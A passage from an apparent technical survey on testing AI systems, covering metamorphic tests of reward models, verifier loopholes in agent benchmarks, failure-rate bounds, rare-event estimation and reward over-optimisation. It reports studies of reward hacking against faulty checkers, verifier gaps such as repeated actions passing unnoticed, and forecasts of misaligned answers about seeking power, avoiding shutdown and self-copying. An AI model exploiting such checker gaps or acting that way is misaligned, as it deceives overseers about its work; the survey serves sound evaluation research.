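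Lower confidence is not necessarily a fault, though. A reward model that is weaker in a language arguably should be less confident in that language, and its ranking of replies may not have changed. To find out whether the weaknesses matter, Zang and colleagues trained policies with five reward models that had scored well in the audit and five that had scored badly. The worse a reward model's audit result, the more training on altered prompts and replies harmed the policy, with a rank correlation of −0.88. The correlation would probably be weaker across all 26 reward models, because this test left out the middling ones.

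### When a broken relation is not a fault

The tester has to choose a relation that fits what the score is supposed to measure. Ludwick and Hsiao point out that adding relevant detail to a summary should lower a score for concision but may raise a score for coverage. They had an AI agent read each judge's instructions and propose suitable relations. For a toxicity judge, the agent took a neutral sentence about a neighbourhood programme and added a remark that compared the residents' association to a daycare room without using swear words. The toxicity score should not go down after this change.

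The agent proposed 133 relations with test cases for the five judges. Of these, 77 passed validation, and 31 exposed at least one fault. On faithfulness, ranking 11 language models by the share of tests they passed gave an order similar to the ranking from human labels (a correlation of 0.85), while tests from a fixed library of changes produced almost no agreement (0.10). But a language model did the validation, so the count of faults depends on another oracle that could be wrong.

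*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) checked 967 broken metamorphic relations by hand and found that only 62% were real faults. Some false alarms came from questions with several right answers. For example, a model that calls David Bowie the singer of "Space Oddity" in one run and its author in the next has changed its answer without making a mistake. The study also found that tests with labelled answers detected more faults overall, although the relations caught some that those tests missed.

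### Systems better than their judges

Checking relations between answers becomes more valuable when no person can judge the answers themselves. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested a chess engine that plays too well for any human to judge, and found that it gave opposite evaluations to some equivalent board positions. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would improve and then worsen over the years, which a record cannot do. A model making legal decisions granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record.

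Each of these contradictions proves that at least one answer was wrong, though not which. Consistent answers prove much less. For example, a chess engine that always undervalues knights will give equivalent positions the same wrong evaluation.

The learned reward in the worked example has this kind of consistent bias:

| Change to a reply | What the relation requires | Score before and after | Result |
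|---|---|---|---|
| Reword a correct short reply at the same length | No change | 0.4 and 0.4 | Pass |
| Put an error into a correct short reply | A lower score | 0.4 and 0 | Pass |
| Put an error into a correct long reply | A lower score | 1.0 and 0.6 | Pass |
| Pad a correct short reply with repetition | No higher score | 0.4 and 1.0 | Fail |

Any relation that doesn't change length will miss the bias, no matter how many replies the tester tries. Changing length may not be enough if the tester looks only at rankings. Suppose the tester lengthens both replies in a type A pair. The correct reply still scores higher, 1.0 to 0.6, so the ranking relation holds. But the Bradley–Terry probability that it wins drops from 73% to 60%, because the incorrect reply now gets the length bonus too. A test of confidence, like the one in *Reward Auditor*, could detect that drop.

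### Faults in executable checks

A program that checks results automatically doesn't favour long replies and gives the same verdict every time, but it may contain faults of its own. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) planted common bugs in checkers for mathematics, structured commands and computer code, then tested them by fuzzing, which means feeding them many deliberately awkward inputs. The checkers accepted 83%, 87% and 56% of the wrong answers respectively. These rates depend on the choice of bugs and inputs, so they don't estimate how bad checkers in ordinary use are. A more informative result is that a simple search that kept whatever the faulty mathematics checker rewarded reached an average reward of 0.97, while a stricter checker judged only 15% of its answers correct.

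Ray also tested checkers that developers use. The open-source program math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, all of which mentioned the right number somewhere without presenting it as the final answer. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60, but could read only 76 of the 100 test answers, compared with 90 for math-verify. Another program rejected all 80 faulty commands because it could not parse any of them, so the result doesn't show how it would treat a readable command with a wrong value.

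Checkers can also miss unrequested changes. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, distinguishes the postcondition, which requires the requested change to have happened, from the frame condition, which requires everything else to have stayed the same. AppWorld and WorkArena are benchmarks in which AI agents operate everyday apps and office software. In one AppWorld task, the agent has to request money from three coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. Abrich took a correct run and repeated its last request, so one coworker received two. The verifier still passed the run because it checked that each coworker had a matching request but didn't count the requests.

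Repeating the last action caused confirmed false passes in 6 of 48 AppWorld tasks, and a rule that counted the new records fixed all six. WorkArena's verifier, run once after the agent had submitted the form, passed all 36 runs that filled in a field nobody had asked for. A script on the page was supposed to flag such changes, but submitting the form loaded a new page and erased the flag. By contrast, AppWorld's verifier rejected all 168 runs with missing or incorrect work. Abrich designed the edits after reading the verifiers' code, so the numbers don't show how often agents exploit such gaps. Repeating an action is a realistic mistake, since 29 failed runs by AppWorld's own baseline agents sent the same payment request twice. Failing to catch extra actions is a serious omission in a test of values, because one of the complaints about GPT-6.1 Astra was that it did more than users had asked.

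Mutation testing can show which of a checker's rejections are untested, but not whether the checker lacks a rejection it needs. Hill (2026), in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, studied a program that checks the evidence for published claims about AI agents. An outside engineer had fooled it by claiming 9,999 results when the evidence contained three, and replacing the contents of the evidence file with the word "null". The program had nothing to compare the claim with, so it found no mismatch and approved it, which Hill calls a vacuous pass. Of the program's 112 statements that could reject a submission, 75 could be deleted, one at a time, without any test failing. Adding tests for the faults Hill had found by hand barely helped. Writing a test for each rejection statement eventually raised the share of deletions that made a test fail to 100%, but the engineer then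 found another vacuous pass.

*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) similarly audited verifiers for agents that operate computers and found that many checked only whether a run's results were consistent with each other. After the researchers tied the verifiers to known correct results, the verifiers caught 5,534 planted errors and a comparison with the correct outcome caught another 6,394. Another 5,929 went undetected, though some of those may have been harmless. In *VerifierBench* (2026), every test suite detects every planted change to its verifier, across 222 tasks. This result covers only the tasks the researchers retained, and detecting every change was one of their checks on those tasks.

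### The oracle gap

A test set can run a great deal of a system and check very little of what happens. Jain, Kalburgi and colleagues proposed a measure of this in a paper on ordinary software, also called *Mind the Gap* but unrelated to the one on language models:

oracle gap = coverage − mutation score

Jain and colleagues compared the code that validates transactions in two cryptocurrency projects. Bitcoin's tests ran 98.7% of the statements and killed 75.85% of the mutants, a gap of about 23 points. Algorand's tests ran only 90% of the statements but killed 99.7% of the mutants, a gap of about −10. Algorand's tests are much better at detecting faults, despite their lower coverage. Because the two percentages count different things, they interpret only the sign and rough size of the gap.

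A large positive gap between coverage and mutation score suggests that the tests need better checks more than they need more inputs. The researchers inspected 26 files with coverage above 80% and mutation scores below 20%, and found missing checks in 19. The other seven were false alarms caused by mutants in places like log messages.

In *Where Tests Fall Short*, Maton, Kapfhammer and McMinn (2026) look for individual statements that tests run but do not adequately check. One example is a function that builds a piece of text from an opening tag, some content and a closing tag. Its one test runs the line that adds the content but checks only for the closing tag, so it would still pass if somebody deleted that line. Of the three methods the researchers tried, deleting statements one at a time to see whether any test fails found the largest number of weakly tested statements. It took a median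 of 20 seconds per Java class, compared with 99 minutes for the slowest method.

The idea also applies to tests of a trained policy. Suppose a company tests its model with 40 requests, one for each principle in its specification, which gives 100% coverage. It then sends the same requests to 20 models with planted behaviours. A grader who reads only the final replies catches 5 of these models, so the mutation score is 25%, 75 points below coverage. If a grader who reads the full record of each model's actions catches 14, the gap falls to 30 points, and the whole improvement comes from the oracle because the requests haven't changed.

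A gap between coverage and mutation score can also come from missing inputs. In the worked example, a test set of correctly labelled type A pairs has 100% neuron coverage but kills only one mutant in three, a gap of 67 points. A better oracle would not help, because the labels are already correct and the set lacks a type B pair. To tell a weak oracle from missing inputs, testers can first improve the oracle while keeping the inputs fixed, then look for new inputs that expose the surviving mutants.

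## What a run of passed tests shows about failure rates

Even with a perfect oracle, a test set will miss a fault if it contains no input that triggers it. If testers draw their cases at random from the conditions of use, they can calculate how likely that is. In the worked example, where 5% of pairs expose the length bias, a random sample of 59 pairs misses it just under 5% of the time.

The calculation also works in reverse, when nobody knows the failure rate. Suppose a system fails on a share p of the cases it meets in use, and testers run n independent tests drawn from those cases. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all of them pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this probability to 5%:

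(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which holds when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. Here, "95% confidence" means that a system with a failure rate above 3/n would pass all n tests less than 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 3/n, because that chance also depends on how plausible a higher rate was before the tests.

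| Tests, all passed | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The bound is an upper limit, and the true rate may be zero. But the last column shows why a clean result can be less reassuring than it looks. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, point out that people use language models so much that events developers never observed are likely to become prominent after release.

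This gives an adequacy criterion with a number in it: to support a claim that the failure rate is below r, a test set needs at least 3/r random cases, all of which the system passes. If one test fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n. The criterion has four assumptions:

- The tests are independent, so that the result of one says nothing about the result of another once the failure rate is known.
- The oracle catches every failure. If it misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n.
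- The system stays fixed. After an update to the weights, the count starts again from zero.
- The tests come from the same distribution as the cases in use. Otherwise the bound applies only to cases like the tests.

Developers can also make the bound misleading by testing many models and reporting only one that passes. A model with a failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. If a company trains 20 such models and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%.

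### Near-duplicate tests

Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from a few templates, so a model that handles one version is likely to handle the others. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction to evaluations in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the average number of prompts per template, and ρ is the correlation between results on prompts from the same template. Suppose a benchmark has 3,000 prompts, made by wording each of 120 templates in 25 ways.

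| Correlation within a template | Effective n | Bound if every test passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 0.1 | 882 | 0.34% |
| 0.5 | 231 | 1.3% |
| 1 | 120 | 2.5% |

The correction is approximate, and Kaur recommends modelling the correlation directly where it matters. That is difficult when every test passes, because the results contain no information about whether failures cluster. Testers then have to estimate ρ from a different model or assume a pessimistic value.

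Published results often leave out the numbers a reader needs to estimate a failure rate. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported a response more harmful than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. That puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. The rate per response is more useful because users receive individual responses, but readers can't calculate it from the card.

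*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found similar problems in other laboratories' reports of zero or near-zero results. An OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task. A thousand runs without a failure would put an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate for that task, but they would count as only one test of how the model handles different tasks.

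### How far a clean result should shift belief

The usefulness of a clean result also depends on which failure rates are in dispute. Kaur compares a failure rate with half that rate and calculates how strongly 520 independent passes favour the lower one. The table gives the results as odds.

| Rates in dispute | No failures in 520 tests | One failure in 520 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | 13.7 to 1 for the lower | 6.8 to 1 for the lower |
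| 0.1% or 0.05% | 1.3 to 1 for the lower | 1.5 to 1 for the higher |
| 0.01% or 0.005% | 1.03 to 1 for the lower | 1.9 to 1 for the higher |

In the first row, even a single failure is evidence for the lower rate, because a tester would expect about five failures at 1%. In the last row, a clean result is almost no evidence for the lower rate. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are large enough to test for common harms but orders of magnitude too small to test for rare, catastrophic ones.

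A failed attempt by experts to provoke harm can also be strong evidence that a model is acceptable. Suppose a team can provoke harm from 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails with a new model, the odds that the model is acceptable are multiplied by 9. With ordinary prompts and the rates in the second row of the table, it would take about 4,400 clean tests to raise the odds as much. But if the team could also provoke harm from 85% of acceptable models, its failure would multiply the odds by only 1.5.

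Testers can measure the first of these percentages with planted-behaviour models, as AuditBench does. They also need the second, the rate of false alarms on acceptable models, which AuditBench does not measure. They have to count a whole campaign as one trial, because a hundred prompts from an expert who adapts each one to the last reply are not independent tests.

### Limits on proving very high reliability

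Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a requirement that software have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Software that just meets this requirement fails about once in ten billion hours. On average, one copy would run for over a million years before failing, and 10,000 copies running in parallel would take about 114 years to produce their first failure.

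One proposed shortcut was to extrapolate from the debugging record. In one experiment, removing six bugs reduced a program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to 0.08%. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to such data and found that the program would reach the required rate after 23 bugs were removed. But the later bugs affect fewer inputs, so they take longer to appear. At ten inputs a second, finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

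Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much other evidence could help. They used Bayesian statistics, in which a tester starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it after each observation. In a simple version of their formula, after t₀ hours of testing without a failure,

chance of another t hours without a failure = (b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)

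where b expresses the tester's earlier evidence as an equivalent number of failure-free hours. A tester with no earlier evidence sets b to zero. After 1,000 clean hours, this tester should expect an even chance of a failure within the next 1,000. A tester who wants an even chance of lasting a million hours, but can only test for 1,000, needs earlier evidence worth 999,000 hours. Nearly all the confidence then comes from that evidence and hardly any from the tests.

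A developer's track record is one possible source of evidence besides the tests. If a method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, and the tester knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight give only a 90% chance. The formula also applies only if the new project resembles the earlier ones, which is doubtful for a model trained by a new method. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining a good track record with clean tests strengthens the case, but not dramatically.

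Another response is to build several safeguards so that no single one has to be extremely reliable. Suppose a system takes the majority output of three versions of a program, each of which fails on one input in a million. If they fail independently, two or more will fail on only about three inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than there would be if the versions failed independently. Some inputs are harder, and different programmers get the same ones wrong. Developers who use several language models to check one another's conduct face the same risk, especially if the models were trained on similar data.

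In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini explained that their earlier work had set no fixed limit on what testing can show, although it was commonly read as saying that software can never be shown to fail less than once in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Cheaper computing had since made much longer tests feasible, which made other doubts more important, such as whether the oracle and the test equipment could be trusted. The same applies to language models, because a large company can generate three million test replies but cannot have people judge them all carefully.

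### Estimating what the tests have not yet shown

The rule of three uses only the number of tests and ignores how varied the results were. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrows a method from ecology that takes this variety into account. An ecologist who catches mostly familiar species has probably seen most of what lives in a forest. In fuzzing, a "species" can be any kind of behaviour that an input triggers.

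Good and Turing devised the estimate behind this method, which grew out of Turing's wartime work on the Enigma codes:

chance that the next test reveals a new species ≈ (species seen exactly once) / n

The share of tests whose kind of behaviour appears only once is an estimate of the chance that the next test will show a new kind, because each of those tests would have shown a new kind if it had come last. If testers sort 10,000 conversations into kinds of behaviour and 20 kinds appear only once, the next conversation has about a 0.2% chance of showing a new kind. If none of the 10,000 contained a failure, any failure would be a new kind, so 0.2% is also an estimated ceiling on the failure rate.

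This ceiling is higher than the 0.03% from the rule of three because it covers harmless novelties as well as failures. It has the advantage of indicating how much behaviour of any kind remains unseen, and *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes how testers can extrapolate it to predict what further tests would discover. But the estimate depends on how finely testers sort the replies. If they sort only by correctness and length, all four kinds soon appear many times and the estimate falls to zero, even though the learned objective could still reward flattery. The estimate also covers only the inputs that the fuzzer can generate, which may differ from those in use.

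### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A single passed test shows little about how close the system came to failing. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same query safely many times and then give a harmful reply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to the open model Llama-3.1-8B. The model gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word. With 10,000 sampled replies per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of them.

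Over so many samples, if the judge wrongly flagged just one safe reply in 10,000, it would flag 63% of requests even for a perfectly safe model. But the same judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms probably explain only a minority of the 74%.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these probabilities to predict failures that had not yet occurred. They measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They then looked at how the highest probabilities grow as the number of queries increases. An invented example shows the pattern:

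| Queries | Highest elicitation probability expected |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

Each tenfold increase in queries halves the number of zeros. A developer who tested 1,000 queries would probably see no failure, but could measure the values in the first two rows and extrapolate to the others. In practice, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare each one is. Extreme value theory gives reasons to expect such a line for many distributions, but not all.

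The method was tested on attempts to get Claude models to give instructions for making dangerous substances. It used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast what would happen with many more. The table compares its errors with those of a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. An error of 1 means a forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Average error, line through the top ten | Average error, bell curve |
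|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. Since the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of thousands on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

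In a further experiment, closer to a test of values, Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, with up to 100,000 different instructions about its role. They used a smaller sample of instructions to forecast the highest probability of a misaligned answer, and were off by 0.05 on average. The error was 0.14 when no instruction in the smaller sample had pushed that probability above one half, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. Jones and colleagues caution that answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect what a model does in more open situations.

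All these forecasts assume that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution. Even then, a small sample may contain none of the most dangerous kind of query. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models, because the method could not predict a rare kind of prompt from scores on common ones.

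Their remedy is to train the model so that its highest risk scores are easier to forecast. They repeatedly split the training prompts into a small set and a large one, forecast the large set's highest risk scores from the small set, and trained the model to reduce the forecast error. The training could only lower a prompt's risk score, so that the model wouldn't become predictable by becoming worse. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error on new prompts about 60-fold. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version reduced it by a median factor of 3.3. Since the assurance now depends partly on this training, testers would need to check that the improvement holds for kinds of prompt absent from it.

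### Making rare failures easier to measure

Testers can also measure a rare failure by making it common and then correcting for having done so, a method called importance sampling. Angell and colleagues altered a model's activations to produce an unsafe version, sampled replies from that, and gave each harmful reply a weight:

weight = (chance that the original model writes this reply) / (chance that the unsafe version writes it)

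Suppose 50 of 500 replies from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model is a thousand times less likely to write each of them. The estimated rate for the original is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need tens of thousands of replies to measure that rate well. In the experiments, importance sampling matched ordinary estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Harmless-looking changes to the wording of a request could also shift the risk by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may not apply to another.

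The method can fail without warning if the unsafe version rarely writes a kind of harmful reply that the original does write. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that such replies get enormous weights when they appear, which makes the estimate unstable even though the unsafe version writes more harmful replies overall. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model. They use its internal activations to decide which half-finished replies are most likely to end in the rare event, and give those more of the sampling budget.

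Importance sampling still has to find examples of the failure. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, has looked for methods that don't. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate how often small language models would produce a particular word fragment when the true rate was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They allowed each method about 65,000 runs of the model and checked the estimates against more than four billion random samples.

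One method for estimating how often a model produces a rare output splits the model's final activations on each input into two parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 real samples into about four billion artificial ones, some of which may produce the rare output even if no real sample did. But it assumes the two parts vary independently. Importance sampling gave better estimates overall, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling.

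Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replaced the assumption of independence with a staged search through the activations. A one-in-a-billion event can be reached in nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance that is easy to measure. Their method was often more accurate than the older one when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. The older method tends to overestimate, so it could do better when underestimates counted much more, and that tendency suits an audit for catastrophic failures.

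So far, these experiments have concerned single word fragments in networks of up to four layers, a much simpler problem than estimating how often a large model would act on a bad value. The center's more ambitious aim is to calculate such quantities from the weights without running any samples. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) does this for simple, wide networks with random weights, which have not been trained and so have no learned objective to test.

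## How far test results carry when behaviour shifts

A failure rate estimated from a random sample holds only for cases drawn in the same way. Cases in use often differ from test cases, because users ask for different things or because training has changed the replies that a reward model has to score. If testers know how large the difference is, they can calculate how much higher the failure rate could be.

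### The density-ratio bound

Sort the cases into kinds. Let q(z) be the share of kind z in testing, p(z) its share in use, and e(z) the system's error rate on it. Suppose that no kind is more than C times as frequent in use as in testing, so that p(z) ≤ C × q(z) for every z. Then

error rate in use = Σ p(z) e(z) ≤ Σ C × q(z) e(z) = C × (error rate in testing)

where Σ adds up all the kinds. The smallest C that works is the density-ratio bound. Theorists also call it a coverage coefficient, because it describes how well the test distribution covers the one in use. It has nothing to do with the share of code or neurons that tests reach.

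Each kind has to be narrow enough that its error rate stays the same. If "medical questions" is a single kind, and users ask about rarer diseases than the testers did, the error rate can rise even though C is 1.

In the worked example, the learned reward 0.4c + 0.6l ranks every type A pair correctly (the correct reply is the long one) and every type B pair wrongly (the correct reply is the short one). Suppose the mix of pairs changes after testing:

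| Kind of pair | Share in testing | Share in use | Ratio | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 95% | 40% | 0.42 | 0% |
| Type B | 5% | 60% | 12 | 100% |

C is 0.60 / 0.05 = 12, so the error rate in use is at most 12 × 5% = 60%. The actual error rate is also 60%, because all the errors fall on the kind of pair whose share grew most. A different reward model that got 5% of each kind wrong would have the same 95% accuracy in testing and the same bound of 60%, but its error rate in use would still be 5%. If the test data had contained no type B pairs, C would be infinite and the bound would not limit the error rate at all.

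Under this bound, if n random tests without a failure limit the failure rate to 3/n in testing, they limit it to 3C/n in use. Testers therefore need C times as many tests for the same assurance.

A single rare kind of case can make the bound useless if it becomes much more common. Suppose a system has a tested error rate of 1%, and one kind of case goes from one in a million tests to one in a thousand uses. C is then 1,000 and the bound is far above 100%. But even if the system fails on every case of that kind, those failures add only 0.1 percentage points, so the true rate is at most about 1.1%. Testers can get a tighter bound by treating such cases separately.

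Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, distinguish the largest ratio from an average ratio weighted by how common each case is in use. The average here is about 2. The error rate in use is at most the square root of the product of this average and the tested error rate, which is √(2 × 0.01), or about 14%. This bound is looser than 1.1%, but it doesn't require identifying the troublesome kind of case first.

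### Picking the best of several replies

Developers rarely know how often users will ask each kind of question, so they can only guess C for a shift in users' requests. They can calculate C when they cause the shift themselves by using a reward model to select replies.

In best-of-n sampling, a reply can win only if it is among the n candidates, and the chance of that is at most n times its chance of appearing in a single draw. So C is at most n, however bad the reward model is. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability. If no two replies have the same score,

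chance that best-of-n returns y = Fⁿ − Gⁿ

where F is the chance that a random reply scores no higher than y, and G the chance that it scores strictly lower. The difference F − G is the original chance of y, and Fⁿ − Gⁿ is never more than n times that.

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) shows that when each reply is very improbable, as long texts are, the ratio is close to n × Fⁿ⁻¹. With n = 16, the highest-scoring reply becomes 16 times as likely, while a reply with a middling score becomes about 2,000 times less likely. Bad replies therefore become 16 times as likely only if the reward model ranks them at the top.

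Suppose 0.1% of a language model's replies are bad:

| n | Limit from the bound | Rate if every bad reply outscores every good one |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% |

The bound is almost exact in the worst case for small n, but it gives no guarantee for large n, where selection can make results worse. Huang and colleagues had a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, answer school mathematics problems, and used reward models to pick the best of 8,192 replies. Compared with taking a single reply, this lowered accuracy by 5.6% with the smallest of four reward models and raised it by 13.1% with the largest. They also proved that for some reward models the loss grows with the square root of n. A larger n makes the candidates more likely to include an excellent reply, but also more likely to include one that the reward model badly overrates.

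### Training against a penalty

Policy training can shift the replies much further. Developers usually restrain it with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model:

KL divergence = average of ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ) over the trained policy's replies

- π(y) is the chance that the trained policy writes reply y.
- π₀(y) is the chance that the starting model writes it.

The fraction inside the logarithm is the density ratio for that reply. The policy that strikes the best balance between the reward r and a penalty of weight β has a known formula:

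π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the average of e^(r/β) over the starting model's replies, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. If scores run from 0 to 1, Z is at least 1, so no reply can become more than e^(1/β) times as likely. With β = 0.05, the limit is e²⁰, or about 485 million.

A policy can come close to this limit if almost all other replies score near zero. Suppose the starting model writes a certain reply once in 100 million attempts, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 1 and everything else 0. The optimal policy would give that reply 83% of the time. Best-of-16 sampling would return it at most 16 times in 100 million. No realistic test on the starting model's replies would have included it.

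The penalty permits this because it averages the logarithm of the ratio, so a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee a small C. A policy that writes the overrated reply 1% of the time, a million times as often as before, and otherwise behaves the same has a KL divergence of only 0.13. At a weight of 0.05, the penalty is about 0.006, which is less than the 0.01 gained in score, so the change is a net gain. By comparison, best-of-16 never has a density ratio above 16, but the upper limit that Beirami and colleagues proved for its KL divergence is much larger, at about 1.8.

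Huang and colleagues favour a different penalty, the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the ratio itself. With the same weight and range of scores, the optimal policy then makes no reply more than 21 times as likely. They built a sampling method on this principle and repeated the mathematics test. With the smallest reward model, the method raised accuracy by 0.9%, whereas best-of-8,192 had lowered it by 5.6%. With the largest, it raised accuracy by 12.4%, slightly less than best-of-8,192 had. Many of the differences in their experiments were not statistically significant, so the method's guarantee is a stronger argument for it than its average results.

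The factor of 485 million describes a policy trained to the optimum, and developers usually stop long before that. In ordinary policy training, a reply influences each update in proportion to its current probability, so a reply that starts out very rare stays rare for a long time, even if its score is far too high. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) proved, for a simplified policy, that errors on sufficiently improbable replies have almost no effect on a training run of limited length. But the probability required falls exponentially as the run gets longer, so the result offers little reassurance about long runs.

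### Over-optimisation

Researchers observed the effects of such shifts before they had this theory. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used one reward model as a stand-in for human judgment. This model labelled the training data for other reward models, the proxies, and could also score every policy trained against a proxy. As policy training went on, the proxy's score and the stand-in's score diverged.

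For policy training, their results followed a formula in d, the square root of the KL divergence:

true reward gained = d × (a − b ln d)

where a and b depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data behind it. With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.5, the true reward peaks at a gain of 1.36 when the divergence is 7.4. By a divergence of 55, the whole gain is gone. Adding a KL penalty increased the proxy's score at a given divergence but brought no measurable improvement in the true one.

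Some newer methods skip the explicit reward model and train the policy directly on human comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods still overoptimize, and that the same formula fits them with the policy's win rate in place of the true reward.

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same pattern outside language. They describe optimizing a learned reward as a kind of distribution shift. In small simulated environments, such as grids that an agent moves through, they chose a true reward and a series of imperfect proxies, then optimized each proxy more and more strongly. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell. The rest showed no such drop, so an imperfect reward doesn't always lead to harm. The drop was more likely when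 the proxy was further from the true reward and the optimization was stronger. They also derived a rule for stopping before the drop, but using it requires a limit on how far apart the two rewards are, which is what testers of a learned reward want to find out.

### What benchmark scores predict

A reward-model benchmark is a fixed test set, while a policy's replies keep changing. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the resulting mismatch between benchmark accuracy and policy quality the "proxy gap".

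RewardBench 2 provides some of the clearest evidence. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, keeping to the topic, and questions with several equally good answers. In the first five, the reward model has to pick one good reply out of four, so guessing scores 25%. About 70% of the prompts come from real users and had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. Its scores predict best-of-16 results much better than they predict the results of policy training. Four of the 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues used for training show how the order can change:

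| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 result | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on a different model from the policy | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Built on the same model as the policy | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Same model, with a less successful training recipe | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Same model, trained on reversed labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The untrained policy scored 54.1 on the tasks in the last column. Of the 17 reward models, the one in the first row was the best on the benchmark and at picking replies, yet training with it barely improved the policy. The one in the third row was far worse on the benchmark but produced one of the better policies. The benchmark did identify the very bad reward models.

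Malik and colleagues found that results suffered when the reward model and the policy had different base models, as in the first row, and also when they were trained on different prompts. Reward models with only the prompt mismatch scored about 66 on the benchmark and produced policies that scored 57.0 and 58.5. Other well-known benchmarks showed the same pattern.

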